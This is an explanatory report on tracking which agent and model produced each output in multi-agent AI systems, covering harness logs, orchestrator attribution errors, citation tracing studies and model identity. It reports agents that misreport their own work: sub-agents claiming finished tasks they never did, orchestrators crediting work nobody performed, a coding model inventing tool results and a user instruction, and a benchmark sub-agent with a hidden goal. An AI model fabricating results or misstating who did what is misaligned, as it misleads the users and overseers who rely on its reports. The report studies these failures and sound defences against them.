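# Tracking which agent and which model produced each output in multi-agent AI systems

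## What has to be recorded, and why it gets lost

In a multi-agent AI system, several agents work on parts of one task. An agent is a language model that can call tools, such as a web search or a code interpreter, and act over many steps. One agent, the orchestrator, divides the task, assigns the parts to other agents (its sub-agents) and combines their results. The harness is the ordinary software around the models that passes messages, runs tools and starts sub-agents. Anthropic's *Claude Managed Agents*, which introduces a hosted service, lists the harness's jobs as deciding when to call tools, managing context and recovering from errors. Each model receives only the text that the harness gives it, while all messages and tool calls pass through the harness.

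Very little of that traffic reaches the orchestrator. In Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, a sub-agent starts with a fresh context window, the text a model can take in at one time. According to Anthropic's documentation, it works from a task message that the orchestrator writes, and does not see the user's conversation or the files the orchestrator has already read. Its searches and tool results stay with the sub-agent. In Anthropic's example, a research assistant explores dozens of files and returns a short summary. The sub-agent may run on a different model from its parent, and by default it may start sub-agents of its own, up to three layers below the main conversation. Anthropic's *Multiagent orchestration* describes a hosted version in which all the agents share one filesystem but each keeps its own conversation history. There the lead agent can also write a program that runs many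 agents in phases and combines their results without the lead agent's involvement.

An artifact is anything a run produces that can be stored and reused, such as a file, a note, a chart or a passage of text. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 71 works on recording what agents do, distinguishes artifacts from occurrences. An artifact has content that can be compared with other content, while an occurrence has an actor and a time interval and is identified by the fact that it happened. A tool call is an occurrence and its output is an artifact, though a plain log often puts both in one entry. In the survey's scheme, an artifact has at most one generating step within a run, so a file that two agents edit in turn counts as two artifacts, an earlier version and a later one.

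Provenance is the record of which inputs, steps, and agents produced an artifact. Authorship is narrower and covers only which agent, running on which model, generated the artifact or a given part of it.

### An example run

In an invented example, an orchestrator directs two researchers and a coder in a run that produces a report, a chart and a script. The first researcher's definition specifies a model that is unavailable, so the harness switches the call to a fallback model, which does the work. The harness cancels the second researcher's call before it returns anything. The coder writes the script, which draws the chart. The orchestrator then writes a closing summary with twelve claims, each crediting one agent with one contribution.

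| What the summary claims | Claims | Compared with the run |
|---|---|---|
| Credit to the agent that did the work | 8 | Correct |
| Credit to the first researcher for a figure that the coder computed | 1 | Misattribution: real work, wrong agent |
| Credit to the second researcher for findings | 3 | Invented contributions: the agent never did the work |

The summary also omits one of the run's ten real contributions. It mentions the other nine and credits eight of them correctly. A reader who has only the summary can't tell the eight correct claims from the four incorrect ones.

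### Four questions inside "who made this?"

Someone who asks who made a chart may want to know which agent role, which model, or which individual run of that model produced it, or which inputs it was made from. Knowing one of these may not be enough to work out the others, and a system may record one and lose the rest.

A role, such as "researcher" or "coder", is a definition made up of a name, a set of instructions, and a list of tools. The name alone does not always identify the definition. In Claude Code, a role's identity comes only from the name field in its file. If two files in the same directory declare the same name, the software loads only one of them, depending on the order in which it reads the disk. Some roles have no file. In the hosted version, the lead agent can define an "inline" agent when it assigns work, and the service does not save that agent's definition.

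An agent's role also doesn't determine which model it runs on. Claude Code checks four places in order and uses the first model it finds for a sub-agent: a parameter in the call, the role's definition, an environment variable, and the parent's model. An organisation's list of permitted models can then override that choice, and a fallback can replace the model partway through the work. In the invented run, the model listed in the first researcher's definition wrote none of its findings. Claude Code flags the substitution in a line at the top of the sub-agent's report, but that line goes to the orchestrator, so a reader learns of it only if the orchestrator passes it on.

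The individual run matters because one role can run many times. Suppose the orchestrator had called the second researcher again after the cancellation and the new call had succeeded. "The second researcher found this" would then be true of only one of the two runs. Claude Code creates a new instance at each call and returns an ID for most sub-agents. An orchestrator can also name its sub-agents, but names are less dependable because a newer agent can take over a name. The software blocks messages to a name that has moved to another agent during the conversation. Even an ID can cover more than one run, because resuming a finished sub-agent starts a new run under the old ID.

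"From which inputs" is also ambiguous. It can mean the documents the harness supplied to a step, the documents the step's output reworks, or the documents without which the step would have gone differently. Wang and colleagues treat these as separate relations and point out that a step may consume ten artifacts and depend on only one. A log directly records only which documents were supplied. To establish dependence, someone has to remove or change the input and rerun the step, or track how information flowed through the system.

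Knowing which agent produced an output likewise doesn't establish which agent was responsible for the outcome. Suppose the chart is misleading because the first researcher passed on a number for the wrong year. A good record will show that the coder made the chart. But deciding whether the coder caused the error requires knowing what would have happened if the coder had acted differently, and a record of who produced each message doesn't show that.

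### Where the link breaks

The harness calls each agent, so at the start of a run it is clear which agent made each contribution. That information can get lost when the contributions are combined into one text. *Agents that Matter* (2026), a study of attribution among agents, prints the prompts its own orchestrator used. The planning prompt requires a structured list that gives every subtask an agent ID, an objective and a focus. The synthesis prompt supplies all the findings and asks for a direct, concise answer to the original task, but it does not ask the model to keep the IDs. A designer could add that request, though the result would then depend on the model copying the labels correctly while it rewrites everything around them. If a program combines the results instead, it can be written to carry each agent's ID along with its result, and anyone can read the code to check, which is not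 possible when a model does the merging.

Nesting makes this worse. If the first researcher had started two assistants, it would have merged their findings into its own message, and the orchestrator would have received their work under the first researcher's name. Shared files have a similar weakness, because a file's current contents do not show which agent wrote which line. *The Chronicles of Foundation AI for Forensics of Multi-Agent Provenance* (Chang and Echizen, 2025) describes the extreme case, a chain of agents in which a later one overwrites or discards what earlier ones wrote, leaving no discernible trace of them in the surviving text.

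Paraphrasing rules out the easiest way to recover a lost source. If the orchestrator pasted its sub-agents' sentences unchanged, a program could find each sentence's source by searching the saved messages. But orchestrators mostly rewrite what they receive. If the coder's script printed 12.4 percent and the orchestrator writes "about an eighth" in the report, a search for matching strings finds nothing, though anyone who saw both would make the connection. Wang and colleagues conclude that string matching is insufficient once agents paraphrase, summarise or aggregate, and they list reliably tracing meaning through long runs as an open problem.

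Attribution can also be lost because the orchestrator's context is limited. Garg (2026) argues in *The Orchestrator's Tax* that the main point of having sub-agents is to keep material out of that context, so repeated file reads, failed approaches and noisy intermediate reasoning are supposed to stay with the workers. Even what the workers return may not last, because harnesses such as Claude Code compact a conversation that grows too long for the model, replacing older messages with a shorter summary. The orchestrator can then misattribute a finding because the text linking it to the agent that produced it is no longer in its context.

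Feeding every transcript back to the orchestrator would be a poor solution. In the session that Garg describes, two status checks each pulled in a background agent's full raw transcript, tens of thousands of tokens (the word fragments that models read), and the orchestrator carried that text through every later turn. This is one engineer's experience, but it suggests keeping the record outside the models. Claude Code partly does this by storing each sub-agent's transcript in a separate file that compaction of the main conversation does not touch. By default it deletes those files after 30 days, so anyone who asks about authorship two months later may have no record to consult.

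Finally, people copy text out of the system. A paragraph of the report goes into an email or a slide, but the log stays on the machine that ran the agents. Chang and Echizen's main objection to relying on external logs and metadata is that they can be separated from the content when it moves between platforms. References that work inside a system can also be meaningless outside it. In one of the research systems that *Who is the Agent to Blame?* (2026) examined, the final report sometimes cited the ID numbers of an agent's internal notes instead of the source documents.

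### Kinds of record

Wang and colleagues judge how far to rely on each record of a run by how it was made. The harness writes an instrumented record as events happen. A person or a model makes an inferred record afterwards, by judging the evidence. A declared record is an agent's statement about itself or its own work.

The invented run could contain all of these kinds of record. The harness's entry showing that it started the second researcher's call, cancelled it and received no output is an instrumented record. If a reviewer compares a paragraph of the report with the first researcher's message and judges one to be a paraphrase of the other, that judgment is an inferred record. The orchestrator's twelve claims of credit are declared records.

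A declared record is the weakest because nothing forces it to match the event. The harness logs a call because the call took place, but a model can describe a call that never happened. A model may also cite a passage it did not use, or act on a stored note it never mentions. Wang and colleagues extend the point to a model's written reasoning, which is also text the model produced, not a direct observation of the computation behind the answer. An orchestrator's summary has the added problem that much of it describes work done outside the orchestrator's context. *Who is the Agent to Blame?* lends some support to this concern. It examined three systems' final reports and traced between 53 and 100 percent of the confirmed errors to the orchestrator.

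Garg's session shows how to handle such an account. Garg had four sub-agents working on a code base and asked the orchestrator to criticise its own decision to delegate. It answered that its status checks had been more wasteful than the duplicated effort of all four sub-agents. Without a count of tokens per call, Garg treated that ranking as a hypothesis, but accepted the running times and the oversized transcripts as facts.

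Instrumented records cannot replace the other kinds. A harness can record which artifacts it supplied to a step and which artifact came out, but however detailed its logs, it cannot determine whether the output reworked a particular input or whether a source supports a claim. Wang and colleagues therefore conclude that a team that must explain an agent's actions later should log each step and put its remaining effort into making runs replayable and into a careful procedure for human judgment. Logging every token would take more resources and provide neither. Instrumented records can also be wrong for simple reasons. A harness that logged the model named in the first researcher's definition, without checking which model answered, would have recorded the wrong model every time.

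### Levels of protection

How a record was produced and whether anyone could have changed it since are separate questions. If a record is only logged to a file or database, whoever operates the system can edit, cut or reorder it. A tamper-evident log is structured so that a reader can detect later changes to its entries. An attested record comes with a signed statement that a named party, program or machine produced it in a stated way.

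An ordinary log is enough for debugging, because the people who read it also keep it. An auditor, a customer or a court that relies on such a log has to trust the operator who kept it. Wang and colleagues found no mention of tamper-evidence, signing or attestation in the descriptions of the agent-tracing systems they compared. They built their selection from fifteen starting works and do not claim it is exhaustive, so better-protected systems may well exist.

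Protecting a record from tampering does not make it accurate. If the harness in the invented run had signed the orchestrator's closing summary as soon as it appeared, a reader could later verify that nobody had altered it, but the summary would still wrongly credit the second researcher with three findings.

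## How an orchestrator's report misstates who did what

An orchestrator's closing report can also name the right sub-agents but get their sources wrong, which the invented run didn't show. Researchers have measured this error more than any other.

### The kinds of error

Swapped credit, as in the invented run, is hard to notice because the work and the agent credited with it both exist. *Your Claude Code Subagent Said It Was Done. It Wasn't*, a post by Claude Fast, which sells an add-on kit for Claude Code, describes a real case. The lead agent credited the wrong sub-agent with a piece of work and kept to that account until someone read the transcripts and corrected it.

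An invented contribution is easier to expose if someone looks for the work. In a post titled *Antigravity bug*, a user of Google's coding tool Antigravity described an agent that claimed to have written a component called RateLimiter and reported 100 percent success on its tests. The user found no such component in any commit on any branch, so there was no code to test.

False claims in an orchestrator's report can originate with its sub-agents. Claude Fast's post describes a session in which four sub-agents reported finishing their tasks, though none had done the work. Each had been denied a permission and had no way to raise the problem. One reported that a data load had succeeded when the database was unchanged. An orchestrator that repeats such a report, even word for word, credits the sub-agent with work that nobody did.

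A report can omit an agent's findings even when no model gets a fact wrong. Claude Code has a mode in which agents work as a team of peers. According to Claude Fast, a member's final message in this mode stays in its own transcript unless the member calls a messaging tool, and the lead receives only a notice that the member has gone idle. If the lead assumes that the member has finished, it will write its report without having seen that member's findings. Claude Fast first told two agents to send their reports if they were running in team mode, and neither did. It then put the same instruction in the task message without the condition, and the one agent tested complied. Three attempts are very few, but the results have a sensible explanation: nothing in an agent's context indicates which mode it is running in.

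An orchestrator can also present a sub-agent's work as its own. In the invented run, it might write "I calculated the growth rate" about a figure that came from the coder's script. *Who is the Agent to Blame?* includes a similar case. A researcher's note said that Berkshire Hathaway would keep most of its major holdings regardless of price, and cited the company's 1992 letter to shareholders. The orchestrator paraphrased the sentence and dropped the citation, so the claim appears in the final report as the report writer's own, with no mention of the researcher or the letter.

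Finally, a citation can reach the published report but point to the wrong place. MS-Agent, the system whose reports sometimes cited internal notes, gives each note a short code that its agents cite, as in "Note: 02e74b". Each note lists the web addresses behind it, and the orchestrator is supposed to replace the code with those addresses before publishing. When it doesn't, the reader gets a reference that leads nowhere. In another system's report, on how central banks manage their reserves, the orchestrator cited one World Bank document for a set of figures that its researcher had credited to a different one. Because that link works, the error is in one respect worse for the reader than a reference that leads nowhere.

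Most of the available measurements concern citations and sources. Direct measurements of credit among sub-agents are scarce, and there is no good estimate of how often an orchestrator names the wrong agent. One likely reason is that checking a citation takes only a sentence and a document, while checking credit requires a saved log of the run and a report that names its agents, and research reports usually name only their sources. The citation figures are still useful because the orchestrator handles both kinds of credit in the same rewriting step, but they don't measure how often it misattributes work between agents.

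### Testing each agent against its own inputs

*Who is the Agent to Blame?* examines deep research systems, which search the web and write long reports with citations. It covers Nvidia's AI-Q, MS-Agent and TrajectoryKit, the three highest-ranked open-source systems on a public leaderboard in May 2026. In all three, searchers condense web pages, researchers write notes from the searchers' results, and an orchestrator produces the final report.

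The usual measure of such a report is citation recall, the share of claims that the cited sources support. It was 58.7 percent for AI-Q, 28.5 percent for MS-Agent and 7.1 percent for TrajectoryKit. A developer can see from these figures that something is wrong, but not which agent to fix. The researchers therefore built a local test, which compares one agent's output only with the material that agent received. The test assumes that this material was accurate and properly cited. The agent must write only what its cited inputs support and carry their citations forward.

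A judge model, GPT-5 mini, applies the local test to one sentence at a time. It first copies out every passage in the agent's inputs that supports the sentence. The copies must match the inputs word for word, which a program can check. If the passages together do not fully support the sentence, the test counts it as a hallucination. In one example, an orchestrator wrote a sentence about a Japanese study of what consumers would pay for safer food. Parts of the sentence appeared nowhere in the orchestrator's inputs. The cited web page did discuss some of those points, so the model may have known about them from training. The test still counts the sentence as a hallucination, because the orchestrator had no basis for the claim in that run.

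If the sentence passes, the judge sets aside any supporting passage that has no citation. If the remaining passages don't support the sentence, the error is uncited input reliance, meaning that the agent used material it could not trace. For example, a sentence about attention mechanisms in financial models had this error because it drew on an uncited part of a researcher's note.

The judge then checks the sentence's own citations. If there are none, as with the Berkshire sentence, the error is uncited output. If there are some, the judge keeps only the input passages whose citations all appear on the sentence. If those passages do not support the sentence, the error is insufficient citations, as with the central bank sentence. Because all of a passage's citations must appear, the judge discards a passage with two citations when the orchestrator copies only one, even if the copied citation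 was the one that mattered.

Graduate students labelled 50 sentences from AI-Q by the same rules, with two students labelling each sentence and a third settling disagreements. The automated test chose the same label as the students in 76 percent of cases, with a kappa of 0.62 (0 means agreement no better than chance, and 1 means perfect agreement). The students' kappa with each other was 0.71 before the third settled disagreements, so some of the test's disagreement with them comes from the difficulty of labelling. This agreement is good enough to compare agents across a few hundred sentences, but the test's label for any single sentence may be wrong.

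The method traces an error in the final report back to its source. It starts with a report sentence that its citations don't support and runs the local test on the orchestrator. If the orchestrator fails, the method attributes the error to it. If the orchestrator passes, its sentence faithfully reflects some passage in its inputs, so the method finds the agent that wrote that passage and tests that agent next. The search ends at the first agent that fails, or at a raw web page.

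Each step back relies on the passages the judge picked out, which matched the students' choices for 75 percent of the relevant sentences. It also relies on the saved log to identify which agent wrote what. In AI-Q, where agents share files, the method attributes each file to the sub-agent that last wrote to it. If two agents had worked on a file, the method would attribute the first agent's lines to the second.

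### Why the orchestrator originates most of the errors

The researchers ran each system on 20 questions, then sampled up to ten sentences per agent on each question to get the agents' own error rates.

| System | Orchestrator's model | Orchestrator's own sentences with an error | Final-report errors that began with the orchestrator |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI-Q | GPT-5.2 | 30.9% | 84.7% |
| MS-Agent | GPT-5 | 16.8% | 52.6% |
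| TrajectoryKit | gpt-oss-20b | 92.5% | 100% |

In AI-Q, the researchers made errors in 70.8 percent of their sentences, and the orchestrator was far more accurate. The orchestrator still accounted for 84.7 percent of the errors in the report, because it writes the report. All of its errors therefore reach the reader, whereas much of what the researchers write does not.

Suppose an orchestrator writes a 100-sentence report and mishandles 31 of the sentences. Its researcher agents wrote several hundred sentences of notes, most of them faulty. The orchestrator handles the other 69 sentences in the report correctly, but six of those repeat errors from the notes. The report then has 37 errors, and 31 of them (about 84 percent) came from the orchestrator, even though it is the most careful agent in the system.

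The direction of the search also pushes the figure up. The search starts at the report and stops at the first error it finds, so it misses any mistake made earlier in the process. If a researcher makes up a statistic and the orchestrator repeats it without a citation, the error is attributed to the orchestrator. The researchers' share of 14.8 percent in AI-Q is therefore best read as a minimum. In TrajectoryKit, the orchestrator got almost every sentence wrong, so the search could rarely continue to the researchers' work. The 100 percent figure therefore doesn't show that TrajectoryKit's researchers were reliable, and by the local test half of their sentences had errors.

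MS-Agent is a partial exception because a separate reporter agent drafts the report and the orchestrator only edits it. The reporter accounted for the remaining 47.4 percent of errors, as one would expect if errors tend to be attributed to whichever agent writes the final wording.

The systems also differed in the kinds of errors they made. About 70 percent of the errors that began with AI-Q's orchestrator were citation errors, as were 99 percent of those that began with MS-Agent's. In these cases, the content was usually based on what the sub-agents sent, but the orchestrator lost or damaged the link to it. In TrajectoryKit's reports, hallucinations accounted for 95 percent of errors, and the orchestrator repeatedly attributed precise, invented statistics to real sources. TrajectoryKit runs a small model in every role, while the other two give their orchestrators the strongest model they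 use. The researchers think model capability explains the difference better than the arrangement of the agents, but they did not test this by swapping models within one system.

An orchestrator can correctly report who contributed something and still pass on a false contribution. In one AI-Q run, a researcher agent invented a procedure for scheduling the size of a computing cluster, including commands that do not exist, and cited the real documentation. The orchestrator condensed this into a vague recommendation to use "managed capabilities" and kept the citation. It summarised the researcher correctly and, as far as it could tell, credited the right source, but it removed the made-up commands, which a knowledgeable reader would have caught.

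Two fixes were tested separately on AI-Q, using 50 questions. One added a sentence to the orchestrator's instructions: "do NOT use information which is not backed by citations." The other replaced the researchers' notes in the orchestrator's inputs with the web snippets those notes cited. Snippets copied from a single page had an error rate of only 3.8 percent, so the second fix replaced AI-Q's least reliable material with its most reliable.

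| AI-Q version | Citation recall | Citation precision |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 64.5% | 87.6% |
| With the added instruction | 69.6% | 91.0% |
| With snippets in place of notes | 69.7% | 94.1% |

Recall rose by about five points either way, and the quality scores of the reports barely moved. The standard errors on recall are between three and four points, so the gain is encouraging but not conclusive. Still, a developer loses little by trying the change.

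The instruction also changed the mix of errors. Sentences with no citation fell from 48 to 13 percent of the orchestrator's errors, while citation errors overall fell only from 70 to 60 percent. The orchestrator apparently began attaching a citation to each sentence, but not always every citation the sentence needed. Because the orchestrator was responsible for fewer errors, the researchers' share of final-report errors rose from 14.8 to 23.0 percent, but this does not mean the researchers got worse.

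### What a handoff does to a judgement about sources

Information that a sub-agent has about a source, such as that it is a rumour, may never reach the orchestrator. *LaunderBench* (Jiao, Liao and Sun, 2026) studied this with invented facts. In its running example, several web pages say that a place called Veramoor was founded in 1204. The pages cite one another, and the chain of citations ends at an anonymous forum post whose author admits to guessing. When given the pages, GPT-4o-mini called the date "widely documented".

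In citation laundering, a model mistakes many copies of one weak source for independent confirmation. The same thing could easily happen with sub-agents. If two research sub-agents each bring back a copy of the Veramoor claim, an orchestrator might write that both confirmed it. It would be right that both reported the claim, but the sentence would still mislead readers because both copies came from one source.

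The benchmark has 100 scenarios of this type, each with five pages about an invented subject, so that no model can answer from memory. Of these, 96 have a matching version in which at least two independent primary records support the claim. The matching versions catch models that express doubt about every claim. Another model checks whether each answer presents the claim as established fact.

Seven of the twelve models tested accepted the claim in 29 to 96 percent of the weak-source scenarios. The other five (GPT-5.5, o3 and the Claude models Haiku, Sonnet and Opus) accepted it in at most 5 percent, while accepting most of the well-supported claims. That result overstates how well Haiku and Sonnet judge sourcing, because they had been reacting to the way the weak source was written. When Jiao and colleagues wrote every page in the same neutral style, so that only the citations showed whether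 the pages shared an origin, Haiku accepted 68 of 100 single-origin claims and Sonnet accepted 53. Only GPT-5.5, o3 and Opus changed their answers decisively when the citations alone changed.

The handoff experiment bears most directly on orchestrators. Four OpenAI models each read the pages, wrote a briefing in ordinary prose, and then answered from the briefing alone. The researchers also asked each model to label the claim's sourcing, and tested the effect of including that label with the briefing. The table shows counts out of 100 scenarios, all with weak sources.

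| Model | Recognised the weak source when asked | Called the claim established, given only its own briefing | The same, with its own label added | The same, with Claude Opus's label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 23 | 96 | 73 | 0 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 55 | 76 | 44 | 0 |
| GPT-4o | 97 | 76 | 3 | 0 |
| GPT-4.1 | 92 | 78 | 8 | 0 |

GPT-4o is the clearest case. It recognised that the source was weak in 97 scenarios, but when it relied on the briefings it had written, it called the claim established in 76. Adding its own one-word verdict to the briefings reduced that to 3. The model had made the right judgement, but the briefings had not conveyed it. GPT-4o-mini recognised few weak sources, so its own labels helped little and it needed a better model to do the labelling.

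With labels from Claude Opus, which identified all 100 weak sources, the four models also accepted every well-supported claim. They were following the labels, and they followed wrong ones just as readily. Jiao and colleagues supplied labels from a deliberately weak model that mistook 41 of the weak-source scenarios for independent ones. This gave the four answering models 164 cases with a wrong label, and they called the claim established in 159 of them. They never did so in the 236 cases with a correct label. Recording a judgement as a fixed label therefore moves the risk of error to the agent that writes the label.

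A label written as a fixed English sentence worked as well as one in a structured data field. Free prose did slightly worse, even when the instructions required the briefing to state how well grounded the claim was. No weak claims got through, but the answering models accepted only 344 of 384 well-supported ones because the briefings added new doubts. It seems important to pass the decision to the next model without rewording it.

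An agent's name may well survive in the same way if the harness attaches it to each finding as a fixed label, but the experiment did not test this. Its labels described sources, each handoff contained a single claim, and the four receiving models were cheap. An orchestrator's report merges dozens of claims from several agents, and a label that stays attached to one claim in a short briefing could still end up beside the wrong claim in a long report.

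### Results for calls that never finished

In the invented run, the harness cancelled the second researcher's call, but the orchestrator still credited that researcher with three findings. Claude Code users have reported a very similar problem with ordinary tool calls. *Why does Claude Code's Opus 4.8 fabricate tool results?* (2026), a page by an independent developer, collects complaints from the product's public issue tracker and describes the pattern behind them.

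Claude Code can run several tool calls from one turn at the same time. If one fails, the harness may cancel the others, and their results then come back empty or as a notice that the call did not complete. The model sometimes writes the missing results itself, and these look like normal output, such as a plausible result from a command or a line reporting success. In issue 63538, the user reported that the model had made up a user instruction as well as the tool output. Issue 63884 describes a variant in which the model starts to report results while the parallel tasks are still running.

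*Two unrelated Claude Code Opus 4.8 failures hit the same week*, by the same developer (Yurukusa, 2026), describes a user who asked for flight prices. The model quoted $891 per person before the search had returned anything, and the search then returned a price of about $645. There were also reports that the model admitted doing this, promised to stop and did it again on the next turn. Another user searched the raw transcript for a tool call that the model claimed to have made and found none.

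All of these are user reports, and the developer who collected them sells a handbook on the problem. Several people independently described the failure, which suggests that it happens, but their reports don't show how often. Some users said it became rarer when they went back to the previous model, Opus 4.7. Yurukusa had no controlled test to support that and, by June 12, 2026, had found no announcement of a fix from Anthropic. The explanation that empty results cause the failure is plausible, but it comes from reading transcripts afterward. Someone could test it by cancelling calls at random and counting the invented results.

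An orchestrator calls a sub-agent as it would any other tool, so there is little reason to think that sub-agents would be exempt. A missing sub-agent result may even be easier to fill in convincingly. The orchestrator's own task message describes what the answer should cover, and a sub-agent normally replies with a short passage of prose that the orchestrator could write itself. The four blocked sub-agents in Claude Fast's session also filled in missing results, in their case after a permission denial. Claude Fast's remedy was to make each agent report any denial in the first line of its message and stop work, which gives the model something true to write where it would otherwise have to report a result.

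Developers have begun to measure whether models report their work honestly. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 4.8, which reports pre-release tests, has separate sections on whether the model passes on flawed results uncritically and whether it summarizes its coding work honestly. Overall, the card finds that Opus 4.8 is much less likely than any earlier Anthropic model to leave flawed code unreported. Anthropic's launch announcement lists honesty as one of the model's most prominent improvements.

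Users were complaining about this same model within days of its release on May 28. Both accounts can be true, because a test of reporting flaws checks whether the model mentions a flaw it can see, while in the users' cases the model had nothing to look at and failed to say so. Improvement on the first does not guarantee improvement on the second. The system card gives five examples of the model falling short of human researchers and labels two of them as fabrication. A more specific test, for credit among sub-agents, would use a run in which some sub-agents fail or return nothing, then count the contributions that the orchestrator attributes to them.

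An invented result can outlast the conversation that produced it. Once compaction replaces earlier messages with a summary, the agent cannot check the summary against them. *Compaction as Epistemic Failure* (2026) documents cases in Claude Code in which a command timed out after printing part of its output, and the summary recorded the partial output as a confirmed result. Later sessions relied on the summary without rerunning the command, even after a change of model.

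*Prune the Summary, Not the History* (2026) examined 35 failed runs of agents that worked from compacted histories and traced each failure to the action that caused it. In 29 of the runs, the agent had acted on a specific entry in the summary. The output returned by the tools supported four of those entries, contradicted three, and provided no basis for the other 22. Because the study examined only failed runs, across just ten task scenarios, its figures don't show how many summary entries are false in general. They do show that an agent will act on an unsupported entry as if it were an established result. The developers of one agent, Hermes, have responded by starting every summary with a notice that tells the model to treat the summary as background.

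If a summary credits a finding to the wrong agent, an orchestrator that writes its final report from that summary has no basis for correcting the error. Developers also can't count on another model to find the source of an error afterwards. *AgentHallu* (Liu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 models on identifying the step that caused a hallucination, and the best was right 41.1 percent of the time.

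## Tying an output to a particular agent and model

The harness has to record identity when it makes each call, because neither an orchestrator's report nor a later reading of the logs reliably shows which agent and model did the work. The first researcher in the invented run has at least six identities, and different parties control them.

| Layer | For the first researcher | Who sets it |
|---|---|---|
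| Role name | "Researcher" | Whoever wrote the definition |
| Instance | The ID of this particular researcher | The harness |
| Run | One piece of work by that instance | The harness |
| Credential | A key or token that it presents to other services | An identity service |
| Model requested | The unavailable model, then the fallback | The definition, then the harness |
| Model that answered | The name that comes back with the response | The model's provider |

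The harness itself assigns agent instances and runs, so it can log both correctly without outside help. Credentials matter once an agent contacts a system outside the harness, because that system may have no other way to tell agents apart. It is hardest to establish which model answered, because the model usually runs on another company's computers and the customer sees only the output text and whatever else the provider sends.

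### The model requested and the model that answered

In the invented run, the harness switched to the fallback model, so it can log both models' names. OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans*, part of an open standard for monitoring data, has separate fields for the model requested and the model that answered.

Even the fallback's name may not identify one model. It could be an alias, a general name such as "gpt-4o" that the provider can point to different dated versions over time. In *Referential Security as a New Paradigm for AI Evaluations*, Ristea and Mavroudis (2026) sent the same request 69,600 times across six OpenAI model names, some of them dated, between March and May 2026. Each response carried a "system fingerprint", a code that OpenAI says identifies the configuration that served the request. The alias gpt-4o shared 121 of its 137 codes with the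 version dated August 6, 2024, which fits OpenAI's documentation of where the alias pointed.

Dated model names didn't return a stable code either. The steadiest one returned 37 different codes in two months, and its most common code appeared in only 18.8 percent of responses. The code also depends on the software and hardware around the model, and OpenAI has not published exactly what it covers, so a new code doesn't show that the model's weights changed. A customer also can't use the code to confirm that today's model is the same as last month's. OpenAI has since marked the field containing the code as deprecated and left it out of its newer interface.

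A model sometimes changes while its name stays the same. In April 2025, an OpenAI update made GPT-4o unusually agreeable, and the company reversed it within four days. Ristea and Mavroudis point out that the name stayed the same throughout. A log entry reading "GPT-4o" from that week would be accurate but would not show which version wrote the text.

Many customers reach models through a gateway, a service that offers many providers' models through one interface. Gateways typically don't disclose their routing decisions, according to *Behavioral Consistency and Transparency Analysis on Large Language Model API Gateways* (2026), so users don't know which model served a request. Gateway catalogues also routinely list the same weights under several names, as Bruckner (2026) notes in *One Token Is Enough*. Two sub-agents with different model names in the log may therefore have run on the same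 model, in which case their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between two different models.

A provider may also secretly run a different model from the one it advertises and bills for, which *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) calls model substitution. *Ventor-QTest* (2026) points out that such a provider can still return the requested name with each response, because it controls that field. The field for the model that answered therefore records a name that the harness observed in the response, but that name is only the provider's declaration.

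### What a displayed name does to an orchestrator

Names can mislead inside the system too. A harness may show the orchestrator a list of available sub-agents and the model behind each one, but the orchestrator sees only text and has no way to check that a sub-agent actually runs the model listed.

Mao, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *Trust the Brand, Lose Control*, measured how much orchestrators rely on the identity labels shown for sub-agents. Their benchmark, TrustFork, published in September, has 1,890 tasks in which an orchestrator can call on four sub-agents. One has a private goal that makes its advice risky, and the other three work for the user. A label gave the sub-agent's model, its tier (top model or cheaper one) or whether it came from the orchestrator's own model family. The software stores each label separately from the link to the actual model, so the researchers could change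 the label without changing the model. Some tasks showed true labels, some showed false ones, and some hid identity altogether. The researchers collected 27,826 valid runs from 16 systems, each pairing one of eight orchestrator models with one of three harnesses.

The orchestrator obtained the risky sub-agent's response in 25.9 percent of tasks with true family labels and 74.6 percent with the labels swapped. Swapping the labels had a smaller effect on the system's final actions, raising the share of tasks in which the risky response governed them from 18.1 to 25.3 percent. Even when the orchestrator had seen evidence against a response, swapping the model names raised adoption of the risky response from 58.0 to 69.9 percent.

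The label may not explain all of these differences. In Mao and colleagues' paired examples, the set of models behind the sub-agents changes along with the label. The benchmark has 63 tasks per scenario, which equals the number of combinations of seven label settings, three risky goals and three rules on how many sub-agents to consult. That seems to leave only one set of models per combination, so differences between label settings may also reflect differences between models. The tripling is large enough that labels probably matter a good deal, but I would not put much weight on its exact size.

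Mao and colleagues also tried three defences, all with Minimax-M3 as the orchestrator model. They scored each defence on eight measures of vulnerability under three harnesses, so each has 24 comparisons with the undefended system. The last three columns give the score for harm left at the end of a run, where higher is worse.

| Defence | Comparisons improved | Harm, OpenCode | Harm, OpenClaw | Harm, Pi |
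|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 17.6 | 16.7 | 20.6 |
| Hide identity labels | 20 of 24 | 18.1 | 14.4 | 22.1 |
| Prove that labels are genuine | 11 of 24 | 24.1 | 16.9 | 23.4 |
| Require a check before acting | 14 of 24 | 17.3 | 17.7 | 21.6 |

Hiding the labels helped most consistently, although final harm still rose slightly under two of the three harnesses. Proving that the labels were genuine raised final harm under all three. Mao and colleagues argue that this happens because proof makes the label more credible without making the advice any safer.

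The harness can keep the real identities in its log and show the orchestrator neutral names such as "A" and "B". The orchestrator can then credit "A" in its report, and a program can fill in the agent and model afterwards. TrustFork measured which agents orchestrators trust but didn't measure which ones they credit, so the effect of neutral names on misattribution is still unknown.

### Giving each agent a credential

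An agent that contacts outside systems needs stronger proof of identity than a name. *AI Agent Authentication and Authorization* (Kasselman, Lombardo and colleagues, 2026), a July draft by employees of companies including AWS, OpenAI and Okta, describes how existing internet standards could supply it. The draft gives each agent exactly one identifier. Before issuing a credential, an identity service checks evidence about the agent, such as its software and where it is running. The credential ties the identifier to a pair of cryptographic keys and expires after a short time. The agent signs with the private key, and anyone with the public key can check the signature.

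If the first researcher requests a document from a company archive, it signs a token made for that request, and the archive checks that the sender holds the right private key. An ordinary API key doesn't prove who sent the request, because it is a fixed string that works for anyone who has a copy. The draft calls static API keys an "antipattern" for agent identity.

Two programs can identify themselves when they open an encrypted connection, but a proxy or gateway between them may end that connection and open a new one, which loses the agent's identity. A signature on the message itself remains when the message is forwarded. It can also cover a content hash, a short fingerprint of the message's bytes, which ties the agent to that exact message.

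Agents usually act for someone else, so a service needs to identify both parties. The draft uses OAuth, a common standard for delegating access, in which a token can name the agent as the client and the user as the subject. If Ana asks for the report and the coder queries a sales database, the database can log that the coder made the query on Ana's behalf. The log would show only Ana if the coder used her password, and would show the orchestrator instead of the coder if the coder used the orchestrator's token.

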